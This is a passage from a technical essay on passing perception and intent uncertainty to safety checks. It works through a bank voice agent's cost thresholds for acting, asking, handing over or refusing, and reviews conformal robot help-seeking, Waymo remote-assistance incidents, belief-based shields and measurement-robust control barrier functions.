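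The objection rules out using stated confidence as the only reason to allow an action, but it is much weaker against passing alternatives to the check. A recogniser's candidates come from the audio, and if they include 1,900, the check can detect that the limit may be breached, even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

It also helps to pass on the source of the uncertainty, because each source needs a different response. Lin and colleagues' taxonomy, based on 120 papers, lists five: an ambiguous request, missing knowledge, an unreliable tool or environment, errors accumulated from earlier steps, and agreement between agents that share the same mistake. For example, the agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but consult a second source when a tool is unreliable. A label such as "two contacts match this name" may therefore be more useful to the check than a score of 70%.

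### Requests that fit none of the intents

All these methods can fail if the right answer isn't among the options. An intent classifier usually divides 100% of the probability among the intents on its list, so even a request that the designers never considered gets a most likely intent. For example, a caller who says "My mother died last week and I need to stop her payments" might reach a classifier whose list has only transfers, balance enquiries and lost cards.

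Converting raw scores to probabilities hides the problem, because the conversion uses only the differences between the scores. If the three intents have raw scores of 1, −2 and −2, the first gets a probability of 91%. Raw scores of 11, 8 and 8 give the same 91%, although the classifier found much stronger signs of all three intents. The check would receive a confident "transfer" in both cases. Adding up the readings doesn't help either, because every reading is based on the assumption that one of the three intents is correct.

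One remedy is to add a "none of these" intent and train the classifier on examples of it. This works best for requests that resemble the examples, but unexpected requests are hard to collect. Another is to set a minimum for the highest raw score, which would separate the 1 from the 11, but classifiers can give high raw scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. The bank could use both remedies and test them on real calls that fit no intent. It won't see the problem in its usual accuracy figure if every test call belongs to one of the three intents.

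The check also needs a rule for the probability assigned to "none of these". If a request has a 4% chance of being a transfer above the limit and a 10% chance of being unknown, reporting a 4% chance of violation would treat every unknown request as safe. The check should receive the two figures separately, because an unknown request may not be a transfer. New evidence can move probability into or out of the unknown category, as in LProp, but LProp's candidate list stays fixed after the handover. The category can show that an option is missing, but it doesn't identify that option.

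## Choosing whether to act, ask, hand over or refuse

A check that receives probabilities must still turn them into a decision. In the bank call, there is a 4% chance that the caller said "nineteen hundred", in which case sending 900 would be a mistake and would skip the verification. The check can let the transfer go ahead, ask the caller, pass the call to a member of staff or refuse. The best option depends on the probability and on the consequences of each option if it turns out to be right or wrong.

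### Thresholds from expected costs

Suppose a wrong transfer costs 300 dollars on average. A question costs 2, mostly in the caller's time, and catches 90% of errors. Handing the call to a person costs 8 and always settles the matter. These costs are illustrative. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected costs are:

- acting: 300p
- asking: 2 + 0.1 × 300p = 2 + 30p
- handing over: 8

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when 300p = 2 + 30p, which gives p = 2 ÷ 270, or about 0.7%. Asking and handing over have the same expected loss when 2 + 30p = 8, which gives p = 20%. So the check should act when p is below 0.7%, ask when it is between 0.7% and 20%, and hand over when it is above 20%.

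| Probability of a violation | Acting | Asking | Handing over | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.50 | 2.15 | 8 | Act |
| 4% | 12.00 | 3.20 | 8 | Ask |
| 30% | 90.00 | 11.00 | 8 | Hand over |

If the recogniser is overconfident, the check might receive 0.5% when the true figure is 4%. It would then allow the transfer at an apparent expected cost of 1.50, when the real expected cost is 12, which is 8.80 more than asking. With 100 such calls a day, the bank would lose an average of 880 dollars a day more than if it had asked.

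The opposite mistake, overestimating the chance of a violation, leads to a much smaller loss. If the true figure is 0.5% and the check receives 4%, it triggers an unnecessary question, for a loss of 0.65. An error that doesn't cross a threshold adds no loss, because the check makes the same choice. This also helps when the recogniser leaves some possible transcripts off its list. If those transcripts put the chance of a violation somewhere between 4% and 14%, asking has the lowest expected loss across the whole range.

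The lower threshold is hard to verify. In 1,000 calls, a 0.5% rate means about five violations and a 0.7% rate about seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Since an unnecessary question does little harm, a bank that can't tell which side of the threshold it is on should ask.

### Different thresholds for different actions

The threshold for asking is the cost of the question divided by the harm it prevents on average when there is an error. It therefore moves with the cost of a mistake. Keeping the same costs for questions and handovers gives these results:

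| Action | Cost of a mistake | Act below | Ask up to | Choice at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between the caller's own accounts | 10 | 22% | 100% | Act |
| Sending money to the caller's sister | 300 | 0.7% | 20% | Ask |
| Sending money abroad with no way to recall it | 3,000 | 0.07% | 2% | Hand over |

A single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least two of these actions. They differ mainly in how easily the bank can undo a mistake.

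The harm an action can cause also depends on the situation. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A table that rates harm by action type would miss this, so the check needs information about whether maintenance is under way. They add that the harm from breaking a common-sense rule often comes long after the action. A blanket left on a space heater is easy to remove at first, but only if someone notices it. An action should count as reversible only if someone is likely to detect the mistake in time.

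Urgency increases the penalty for asking or handing over. Suppose the caller has to pay a deposit within minutes, so the delay adds 5 to the penalty for asking and 60 to the penalty for handing over. The check should then act below 2.6%, ask above that, and never hand over. At 4%, it would still ask. Sometimes a system can act first and ask afterwards. An emergency line that is unsure of the caller's symptoms can send an ambulance and keep asking questions, because it can still recall the ambulance.

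### When refusing is the right choice

Refusing does little to resolve doubt about an amount. If the agent is unsure whether an honest caller wants to send 900 or 1,900, refusing means the caller sends nothing. Refusal makes more sense when the doubt is about whether the action should happen at all, for example because a fraudster may be coaching the caller. Asking the caller to confirm the amount is a weak check in that case, since a coached caller will probably confirm it.

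Let q be the chance of fraud, and suppose wrongly refusing an honest caller costs $20. The expected cost of refusing is $20 × (1 − q), so refusing is cheaper than an $8 handover only when q is above 60%. If an honest caller urgently needs the money and a refusal would cost $400, the threshold rises to 98%.

At night there may be nobody to take the call. If a wrong transfer still costs 300, a 10% chance of fraud gives acting an expected cost of 30. Refusing has an expected cost of 18 for the ordinary payment and 360 for the urgent one. The bank should therefore refuse the ordinary payment and allow the urgent one, even though the evidence of fraud is the same. A system that treats refusal as automatically safe ignores the expected cost of refusing the urgent payment.

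Fraudsters also claim to be in a hurry, so the bank shouldn't judge how harmful a refusal would be from the caller's word alone. It could look for other evidence, such as whether the payee is a hospital, or hold the payment for an hour while it contacts someone the customer has already named.

### Confirmation in early dialogue systems

Researchers who built telephone dialogue systems faced the same choice long before language-model agents existed. *DialPort* (2016), a project that connected research systems with real users, separates two kinds of failure, a distinction it credits to Bohus and Rudnicky (2003). In a non-understanding, the system can't extract anything usable from what the user says, and it can reply "can you repeat that?" In a misunderstanding, the system extracts a wrong value and has no obvious sign of a problem.

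To catch misunderstandings, the *DialPort* dialogue engine tracks which details have changed since the user last confirmed them and asks about each one. A bank's safety check could use the same record to require that the caller has confirmed the current amount and payee, so that a "yes" given before a correction no longer counts.

A system can confirm a detail explicitly or implicitly. An explicit confirmation asks only about that detail, as in "You want to send nine hundred dollars. Is that right?" An implicit confirmation mentions the detail while asking for the next one, as in "Which account should the nine hundred dollars come from?" Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but the caller has to notice any mistake and interrupt the sequence of questions to correct it.

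*On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a real exchange with Dialogos, an Italian system for train enquiries. The system got the arrival city wrong and included the wrong city in its next question. The user ignored the question and corrected the city. To handle this, the system had to expect a possible correction even though it had asked for something else. A simpler system would have searched the reply for the detail it had asked for and kept the wrong city.

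*Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* compared two dialogue systems, one of which implicitly confirmed the cities while asking for the departure time. That system's performance depended more on how well the earlier stages had recognised and understood the caller. The rate of implicit recovery from recognition and understanding errors differed between the systems but was the same for new and experienced users, which suggests that designers can't rely on users' practice to make up for a weak recovery method.

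Implicit confirmation is reasonable for a train enquiry, because the user can ask again. For a payment, an answer to the next question is poor evidence of consent, because a caller who replies "my checking account" may not have been listening to the amount.

Many systems chose between these strategies with two fixed confidence thresholds. They rejected answers below the lower threshold and asked the user to repeat them, asked the user to confirm answers between the two, and accepted answers above the upper threshold. The expected-cost rule can be used to set the upper threshold. For example, if any wrong amount costs 300, the bank should accept an amount without confirmation only when it is at least 99.3% confident in it.

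Later dialogue managers kept probabilities for what the user might want and updated them after each answer. In the earlier bank example, the caller repeated the amount and the output was "nineteen hundred", which raised the chance of a violation from 4% to 45%, so the check would hand the call over. Suppose the output is "nine hundred" instead, and that this output is ten times as likely when the caller says "nine hundred" as when they say "nineteen hundred". The chance of a violation then falls to 0.4%, and the check allows the transfer. Asking the caller to repeat the amount is useful because the two answers lead to different actions.

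### How to ask

A good confirmation question states the detail that affects the decision. "Nine hundred dollars to Maria Lopez, is that right?" gives the caller a chance to notice a mistake, whereas "Shall I go ahead?" lets them agree without hearing the amount.

The system can also mishear the answer. Suppose the question introduces a new 300-dollar error in 0.5% of the calls that were correct to begin with. The expected cost of asking becomes 2 + 30p + 1.5 × (1 − p), and the threshold for asking rises from 0.7% to 1.3%. Below that threshold, asking costs more on average than acting without asking.

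Yes-or-no questions are especially risky on a phone line, since recognisers sometimes output "yes" or "okay" when nobody has spoken. Asking the caller to repeat the amount is safer, because silence or a cough is unlikely to produce a matching number. Asking for it digit by digit helps further, because "nine zero zero" and "one nine zero zero" differ by a whole word, while "nine hundred" and "nineteen hundred" differ by one syllable. The agent can then read the amount back.

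A second channel can avoid the speech recogniser. The caller could type the amount on the keypad or approve it in the bank's app. The app has to show the amount and payee that the bank will use, not only an "approve" button. This protects against a bad phone line but not against a fraudster who is telling the caller what to press.

Questions also become less effective if the bank asks too many. People who confirm twenty correct payments in a row will probably pay less attention to the next one, so the 90% catch rate may fall as the bank asks more often. The bank should measure that rate while asking as often as it plans to in practice.

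### Robots that ask when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask. Their method, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and it proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
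3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled examples, keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses.

For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might see a plastic bowl and a metal one. If both remain in the set, the robot asks which one the user means. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

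In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but its instructions included only some of them. The target was to produce a correct plan in 75% of trials.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding options until their probabilities reach a set total | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

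KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate, but a person had to help in almost every trial. In a second test, in an office kitchen, success rose from 51% to 76%, with a person helping in 67% of trials. The plan was correct in 87% of the kitchen trials, so some of the failures came from carrying it out.

With GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing between the options, KnowNo still met its 85% target for planning but needed help 86% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the scene description is correct and that the person always chooses correctly. If the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the set may contain only one option, and that option may be dangerous.

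KnowNo counts options and ignores what they would cost, so it can disagree with the expected-cost rule. Take the bank's earlier conformal threshold, which keeps amounts with a probability of at least 0.30:

| Candidate amounts | KnowNo's rule | Expected-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| 900 at 0.96 and 1,900 at 0.04 | Act | Ask |
| 900 at 0.55 and 905 at 0.45, both under the limit | Ask | Act, if only the limit matters |
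| 900 at 0.58 and 1,900 at 0.42 | Ask | Hand over |

The first row matters most for safety. A prediction set with a 90% coverage guarantee can leave out an unlikely but seriously harmful possibility. For a safety check, it is better to use the set to confirm that the right answer is among the candidates, and to choose the action by weighing how bad each possible mistake would be.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the signal that triggers a question. Lin and colleagues describe a method that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. This is useful because the user can explain which bowl they meant but may not be able to tell the robot how to grip it. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a model to request help based on how a robot model's uncertainty changes over time. The model worked best with detailed labels of when help was needed. The study used conformal prediction only as a baseline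 and concludes that robots acting over many steps need methods designed for that.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) kept conformal prediction but calibrated it on complete routes, using agents that followed written directions through scanned buildings. Treating each step as a separate calibration case didn't work. With a 90% target, the prediction sets for one agent, DUET, contained the right action only 85.4% of the time in new buildings.

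ENCP gives each action the score

(1 − probability of the action) ÷ (2 − probability of the most likely action).

It then takes the worst score of a correct action on each calibration route and uses those scores to set the threshold. Dividing by the favourite action's probability admits more actions when the agent has no clear favourite. With a threshold of 0.5, an action needs a probability of at least 45% if the favourite has 90%, but only 25% if the favourite has 50%. Coverage for DUET rose to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7.

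If every set with more than one action triggered a question, the agent would ask most of the time. Feliren and colleagues therefore tried different limits on the size of the set:

| When the agent asks | Share of decisions with help | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

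The first questions were the most useful. Each additional percentage point of help raised success by about 0.9 points at first, then by 0.5 and finally by 0.2. A company could compare those gains with the cost of its staff.

The helper in this test was a program that knew the correct route and never made a mistake, so 98.8% is an upper limit on what people could achieve with the same questions. Feliren and colleagues also tried the size limits on the test routes, so a limit chosen in advance might do worse. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to routes where the agent gets help, because each correction changes what the agent sees next.

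### Whether people catch the errors

The thresholds for the bank call depend heavily on r, the share of errors that a question catches. Asking costs 2 + 300 × (1 − r) × p. If r is 90%, asking is the cheapest option when p is between 0.7% and 20%. If r is 50%, that range shrinks to between 1.3% and 4%, and the bank call is at its upper end. If r is below 25%, asking is never the cheapest option.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* gives reason to doubt that people reviewing transcripts catch a high share of the errors. The study covers thirteen young British men, each speaking for about five minutes in a quiet room. Of the wrongly substituted words and phrases, 26.5% made sense and sounded like the original but changed the meaning. A reader would have little reason to question these errors, which numbered about 210, or three per minute of speech.

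The study didn't test reviewers, but it cites a pilot by one of its authors in which fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good. The study's three authors, all trained in phonetics, corrected the transcripts in turn and still found errors that earlier rounds had missed. They attribute this to priming, where reading a transcript influences what a listener then hears.

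A bank's caller is in a better position than these reviewers because they know how much they want to send. The pilot is more relevant to a staff member who takes over a call and reads the transcript first. That person may simply approve the 900. To make a handover worth 8 dollars, the bank should have the staff member ask the caller for the amount before seeing the agent's version.

If staff also miss 10% of errors, a handover costs 8 + 30p dollars, always 6 dollars more than asking the caller. A handover is worth this extra cost only if staff catch substantially more errors than would be caught by asking the caller.

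Staff also have to be available. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 driverless taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer at most 2.8 requests per car per hour. A sudden rise in requests can produce a queue, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

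### What a remote assistant answered in a school-bus case

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, shows how a handover can turn a safe decision into an unsafe one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

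This is the only school-bus case for which the NTSB has published the assistant's answer, and human error doesn't explain the wider pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes a series of cases in autumn 2025 to its software. After the cars stopped for a bus, the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they moved on. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents now under review happened after November. The regulator is still examining what caused the incidents and whether the update was adequate.

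The NTSB doesn't explain why the assistant said "No", but the wording of the question may have contributed. It asks two things at once, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals aren't active. The traffic rule depends on the signals, so a more direct question would have been "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arm out?"

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on seven companies, argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Waymo's average within the United States is 0.15 seconds and the bus was still displaying its signals when the car drove off. None of the seven companies disclosed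 how often their cars need help, so the assistants' error rate can't be calculated.

A car could treat a person's answer as evidence and combine it with its own sensor data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's cameras give a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 19 times as likely if they are off as if they are active, so the new odds are 9 to 19, which leaves a 32% chance that children are boarding. Waiting a little longer would do very little harm compared with driving past boarding children, so the car should stay where it is and ask again.

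## Robot controllers that allow for perception error

A moving robot often has no time to ask a person about a doubtful sensor reading. Its controller can instead leave a margin for the error. Suppose a robot measures 5.0 m to a person who is standing still. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so at speed v it needs

stopping distance = 0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 2).

Setting this equal to 5.0 m gives a top speed of 3.58 m/s. If the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.8 m, the person could be only 4.2 m away, and the limit must fall by 10%, to 3.22 m/s, for the robot to stop in time. A robot that drove at 3.58 m/s without allowing for the error could hit the person at 1.8 m/s.

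This calculation is easy because a nearer person is always the worse case and the largest error is known. Often neither is true. A robot may need to steer left if an obstacle is in one place and right if it is in another, and a neural network that estimates distance from images has no known maximum error.

### Shields that consider several possible states

A shield is a safety check that removes unsafe actions from the choices an agent has in its current state. Many shields work on discrete systems, which have a finite list of states and actions, and assume the agent knows its state. If the agent misperceives its state, the shield applies a correct rule to the wrong state, as the bank's check did with 900.

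The conformal shield that Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe works from a set of possible states instead:

1. For each state and action, calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards.
2. Approve the action for that state if this chance is at most a limit λ, such as 0.1.
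3. Use conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99%.
4. Allow only actions that have approval for every state in the set.

Suppose an aircraft's camera narrows its position to two possibilities, "slightly left of the centre line" and "on the centre line". If going straight or right is safe in the first state and any direction is safe in the second, the shield allows straight or right. If "far right" is also possible, and only a left turn is safe there, no action is safe in all three states and the agent needs a fallback action.

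The shield needs a model of how actions change the state, but it doesn't need a model of how a camera produces images, which would be very hard to build. The number of possible sets of states grows quickly, reaching 32,767 for 15 states, so it can take less computation to work out the allowed actions only for the sets that come up.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. They divided its distance from the centre line into five bands and its heading into three, giving 15 states. They collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. They used a program to calculate the probability of each outcome over runs of up to 30 steps from the measured error rates. The baseline was a shield that used only the most likely state.

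They tried coverage of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but it produced larger sets and left the robot stuck more often. The robot completed more runs than the baseline at 95% coverage but fewer at the two higher settings, because it was very likely to get stuck. Getting stuck also explains some of the fall in failures, since a run that ends early can't fail later. Comparisons of shields therefore need to include completed runs as well as failures.

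### What the conformal shield leaves unproved

Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of failure over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

This global bound holds only if perception is perfect, the agent starts in a safe state and it never gets stuck. Even then, the bound can be too weak to be useful. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit in the taxiing study, it reaches 96% after 30 steps. Keeping the bound to 5% over the same 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017, and few actions might meet that limit.

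The paper leaves two guarantees for imperfect perception to future work. One is a similar bound for the whole run. The other is a local guarantee that, at each step, an allowed action would meet the limit λ in the true state with at least the chosen probability, such as 99%. The abstract presents local safety as a result, but the main text doesn't prove it.

The local guarantee is hard to establish because conformal coverage is guaranteed only for images like those in the calibration set. Those images initially come from an agent that acts at random without a shield. A shielded agent visits different states, perhaps including more where perception is poor. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded agent, recalibrating on its images and repeating, but they haven't investigated whether this would establish the guarantee. Even if it did, the guarantee would assume perfect perception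 after the current step.

### Keeping a range of beliefs

The conformal shield ignores earlier images and treats every state in its set as equally important. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead update a belief about the state after every action and observation in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, much as the bank's agent could update its belief about an amount. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the agent never sees the true state, only outputs that depend on it.

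To update its belief, the shield needs the rate at which perception produces each output in each state. A team can only estimate these rates from a limited number of labelled images, so the shield uses an interval for each rate. These intervals give a range of beliefs, and the shield allows an action only if the action's chance of being safe is at least a threshold β under every belief in the range.

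The paper works through a case with two states, which could be "path clear" and "path blocked". The belief that the path is clear starts between 40% and 60%. The detector then outputs "clear", which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the path is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when it is blocked. The lowest possible new belief is

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If driving on is safe only when the path is clear, a shield with a threshold of 60% blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would have a belief of 73% and let the robot drive on.

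An earlier shield tracks only which states remain possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines it with learning agents. The shield needs no error rates, but it restricts the agent as much for a state with a probability of 0.01% as for one with 49%. In Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing test, it blocked almost every run from the start.

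The exact range of beliefs is too complicated to track, because the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with each step. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a larger, simpler region. This method is slow and may block some safe actions, but it is sound because it never allows an action that the exact range would block. Their faster version follows 500 sample beliefs and has no soundness guarantee, because the samples may not include the worst belief.

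They ran 200 simulations for each setting on four benchmarks. For the two grids and the taxiing task, the table uses the threshold with the fewest failures for each shield. For the cart, it uses the threshold with the most safe runs.

| Benchmark | States / perception outputs | Single belief | Sound range | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 16 / 16 | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck | 26.5% failed, 26.5% stuck |
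| Grid with obstacles | 50 / 3 | 16% failed, 52% stuck | 6% failed, 80% stuck | 8% failed, 86% stuck |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 82 / 82 | About 97–99% safe | Too slow | About 97–99% safe |
| Grid with limited fuel | 344 / 29 | None failed, many stuck | Too slow | None failed, all stuck |

On the obstacle grid, the sound range reduced failures by 10 points compared with a single belief, but completed runs fell from 32% to 14%. On the cart, each output nearly identifies the state, so simpler shields do just as well. On the fuel grid, a shield that used only the current output completed about 97% of runs at a looser threshold. The sound range is therefore most useful for small systems where one output could come from several states.

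The small differences are weak evidence, because Scarbro and Mangal chose the thresholds after seeing the results. In the taxiing task, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the sound shield's failure rate from 25.5% to 34%. A stricter shield should usually fail less often, so chance probably contributed to the 25.5%.

The sound shield guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence in the labelled data, that the chance of staying safe for a whole run of H steps is at least (β × γ)ᴴ. γ is the minimum chance that an action approved for the true state keeps the system safe for one more step, and it equals 1 in all four benchmarks. With β = 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps of taxiing is 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided failure. A 95% guarantee for the same 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997.

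Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield on the 2025 taxiing data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. The sound range failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. The conformal shield is better if stopping is harmless, but it hardly ever completes a run.

Error rates estimated separately for each state still hold when the controller changes, because the agent may visit difficult states more often but the rate within each state stays the same. They no longer hold if fog pushes them outside their intervals. The belief can also become overconfident if a smear on the lens causes the same mistake in every image, just as it can when a recogniser reads one recording several times.

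### Control barrier functions with measurement error

Many robots choose from a continuous range of speeds or forces instead of a short list of actions. A control barrier function, h(x), gives each state x a number that is zero or higher if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The controller must keep

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but not at all at the boundary. To count as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one control that meets this condition in every safe state.

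Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a standing person and can set its speed v directly. Let h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres, and let α(h) = 0.5h. Driving towards the person reduces h at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 5 m away and must stop at 1 m. A safety filter keeps the planner's speed if it is within this limit and otherwise lowers it to the limit.

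The filter is only as good as its estimate of d. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for the error. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, their condition is

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(y) × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

- x̂ is the estimated state, and y is the measurement behind it, such as a camera image.
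- L_f h(x̂) is how fast h would change without any control.
- L_g h(x̂)u is the change that the control adds.
- ε(y) is the largest possible error in the estimate for this measurement.
- K₁, K₂ and K₃ limit how much L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change for each unit of error in the state.
- ‖u‖ is the size of the control. The robot may be wrong about what its control will do, so a stronger control needs a larger margin.
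- −α(h(x̂)) is the fastest fall in h that the rule permits.

For the robot and the standing person, only K₂ matters, and it equals 0.5. With an error of up to 0.8 m, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 1) − 0.4, where d̂ is the measured distance and the 0.4 would be zero if there were no error. At a measured 5 m, the speed limit falls from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s, as if the robot had assumed a distance of 4.2 m.

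If the error is too large, there may be no control that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues calculate how much error is tolerable in each state. They propose collecting more training images where the tolerance is small, because a perception model usually makes smaller errors where it has more data.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway with a camera-based estimator trained on 800 images. With an ordinary filter, the Segway left its safe range of tilt and rotation. With the robust filter, which assumed a maximum error of 0.2, it stayed inside. The comparison covers only one run of each filter, so it doesn't measure reliability. The estimator's largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed maximum. Dean and colleagues note that analyses of machine learning usually focus on average error, whereas this guarantee needs a limit on the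 error in every state.

A follow-up, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), compares two ways of adding robustness. Point-based filters, such as the one by Dean and colleagues, evaluate the condition at the estimated state and add a margin, but they tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Set-based filters search for a control that is safe in every possible state. They can become too cautious when an obstacle might be on either side, because no single steering direction suits both cases.

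Rober and colleagues combine the approaches. Their filter assumes the worst case for how the system would move on its own, but uses the estimated state to judge what the control will do:

(lowest value of L_f h(s) + α(h(s)) over all possible states s) + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter can then fail only if it wrongly estimates the control's effect. After choosing a control, it can calculate whether that error could be large enough to make the control unsafe. If not, it certifies the control as safe for that step.

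They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the guarantee. With this version, a four-legged robot crossed an obstacle field despite errors in its estimated position that had made it collide when using an ordinary filter. A team that needs a proof would still have to use the slower version and check its certificate.

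### Dangers missing from the estimate

A robot can't reliably keep a 0.8 m margin around a person its detector has missed. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) points out that measurement-robust barrier functions cover errors in the estimated state but not failed detections. The paper models the chance of detecting an unsafe region from each relative position and uses this to bound how far a robot can travel safely.

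The main difficulty is that errors in successive observations are correlated. A detector that misses a person because of dark clothing will probably miss them in the next image too, so multiplying the miss rates for each image would understate the danger.

The sensor may also be unable to measure the dangerous quantity. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and its safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. After adding an infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

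This was hard to see from the usual accuracy figure. A simple classifier using the colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images, was only 63%, where guessing would score 50%. A team should check balanced accuracy before adding a margin, because a margin around a position can't make up for missing temperature information.

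### Perception contracts

A perception contract sets out which errors a perception component may make without making the whole system unsafe. For each true state, it gives a set of permitted outputs. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a contract must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** the component's actual output is always in the permitted set.
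- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the system safe whichever permitted output it receives.

For example, a contract might require the reported distance to be between 17 and 22 m when the car ahead is 20 m away. Engineers can test the camera software against this range and separately prove that the controller brakes in time for any value within it. The proof applies only in conditions where the software stays within the range.

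Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, used data to refine contracts for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their method identifies conditions in which the system is safe and can find others that may make it unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could use the result to decide when not to rely on the camera.

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a car doesn't know while driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore works in the other direction, using a learned model to predict an error bound from the perceived value. Miao and colleagues similarly collect all the states that could have produced the current output. Their system then picks the riskiest one and gives the controller the observation that perfect perception would have produced in that state. If the camera reports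 20 m but the true distance could be from 15 to 23 m, the controller acts as if the car ahead were 15 m away.

This works if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. That assumption is reasonable for braking behind another car, but less so for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane is at the same risk as one near the right edge, but the two cars need to steer in opposite directions.

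Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a driving simulator, using 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With real camera software, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

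They attribute the other 12 failures to missing states. The safety proof requires the set of possible states to always contain the true state, but the sets produced by their trained neural network did so only 91.2% of the time on test data. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller but only 6 with another, so a team should test the correction with the controller it plans to use.

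### Error bounds that vary with the state

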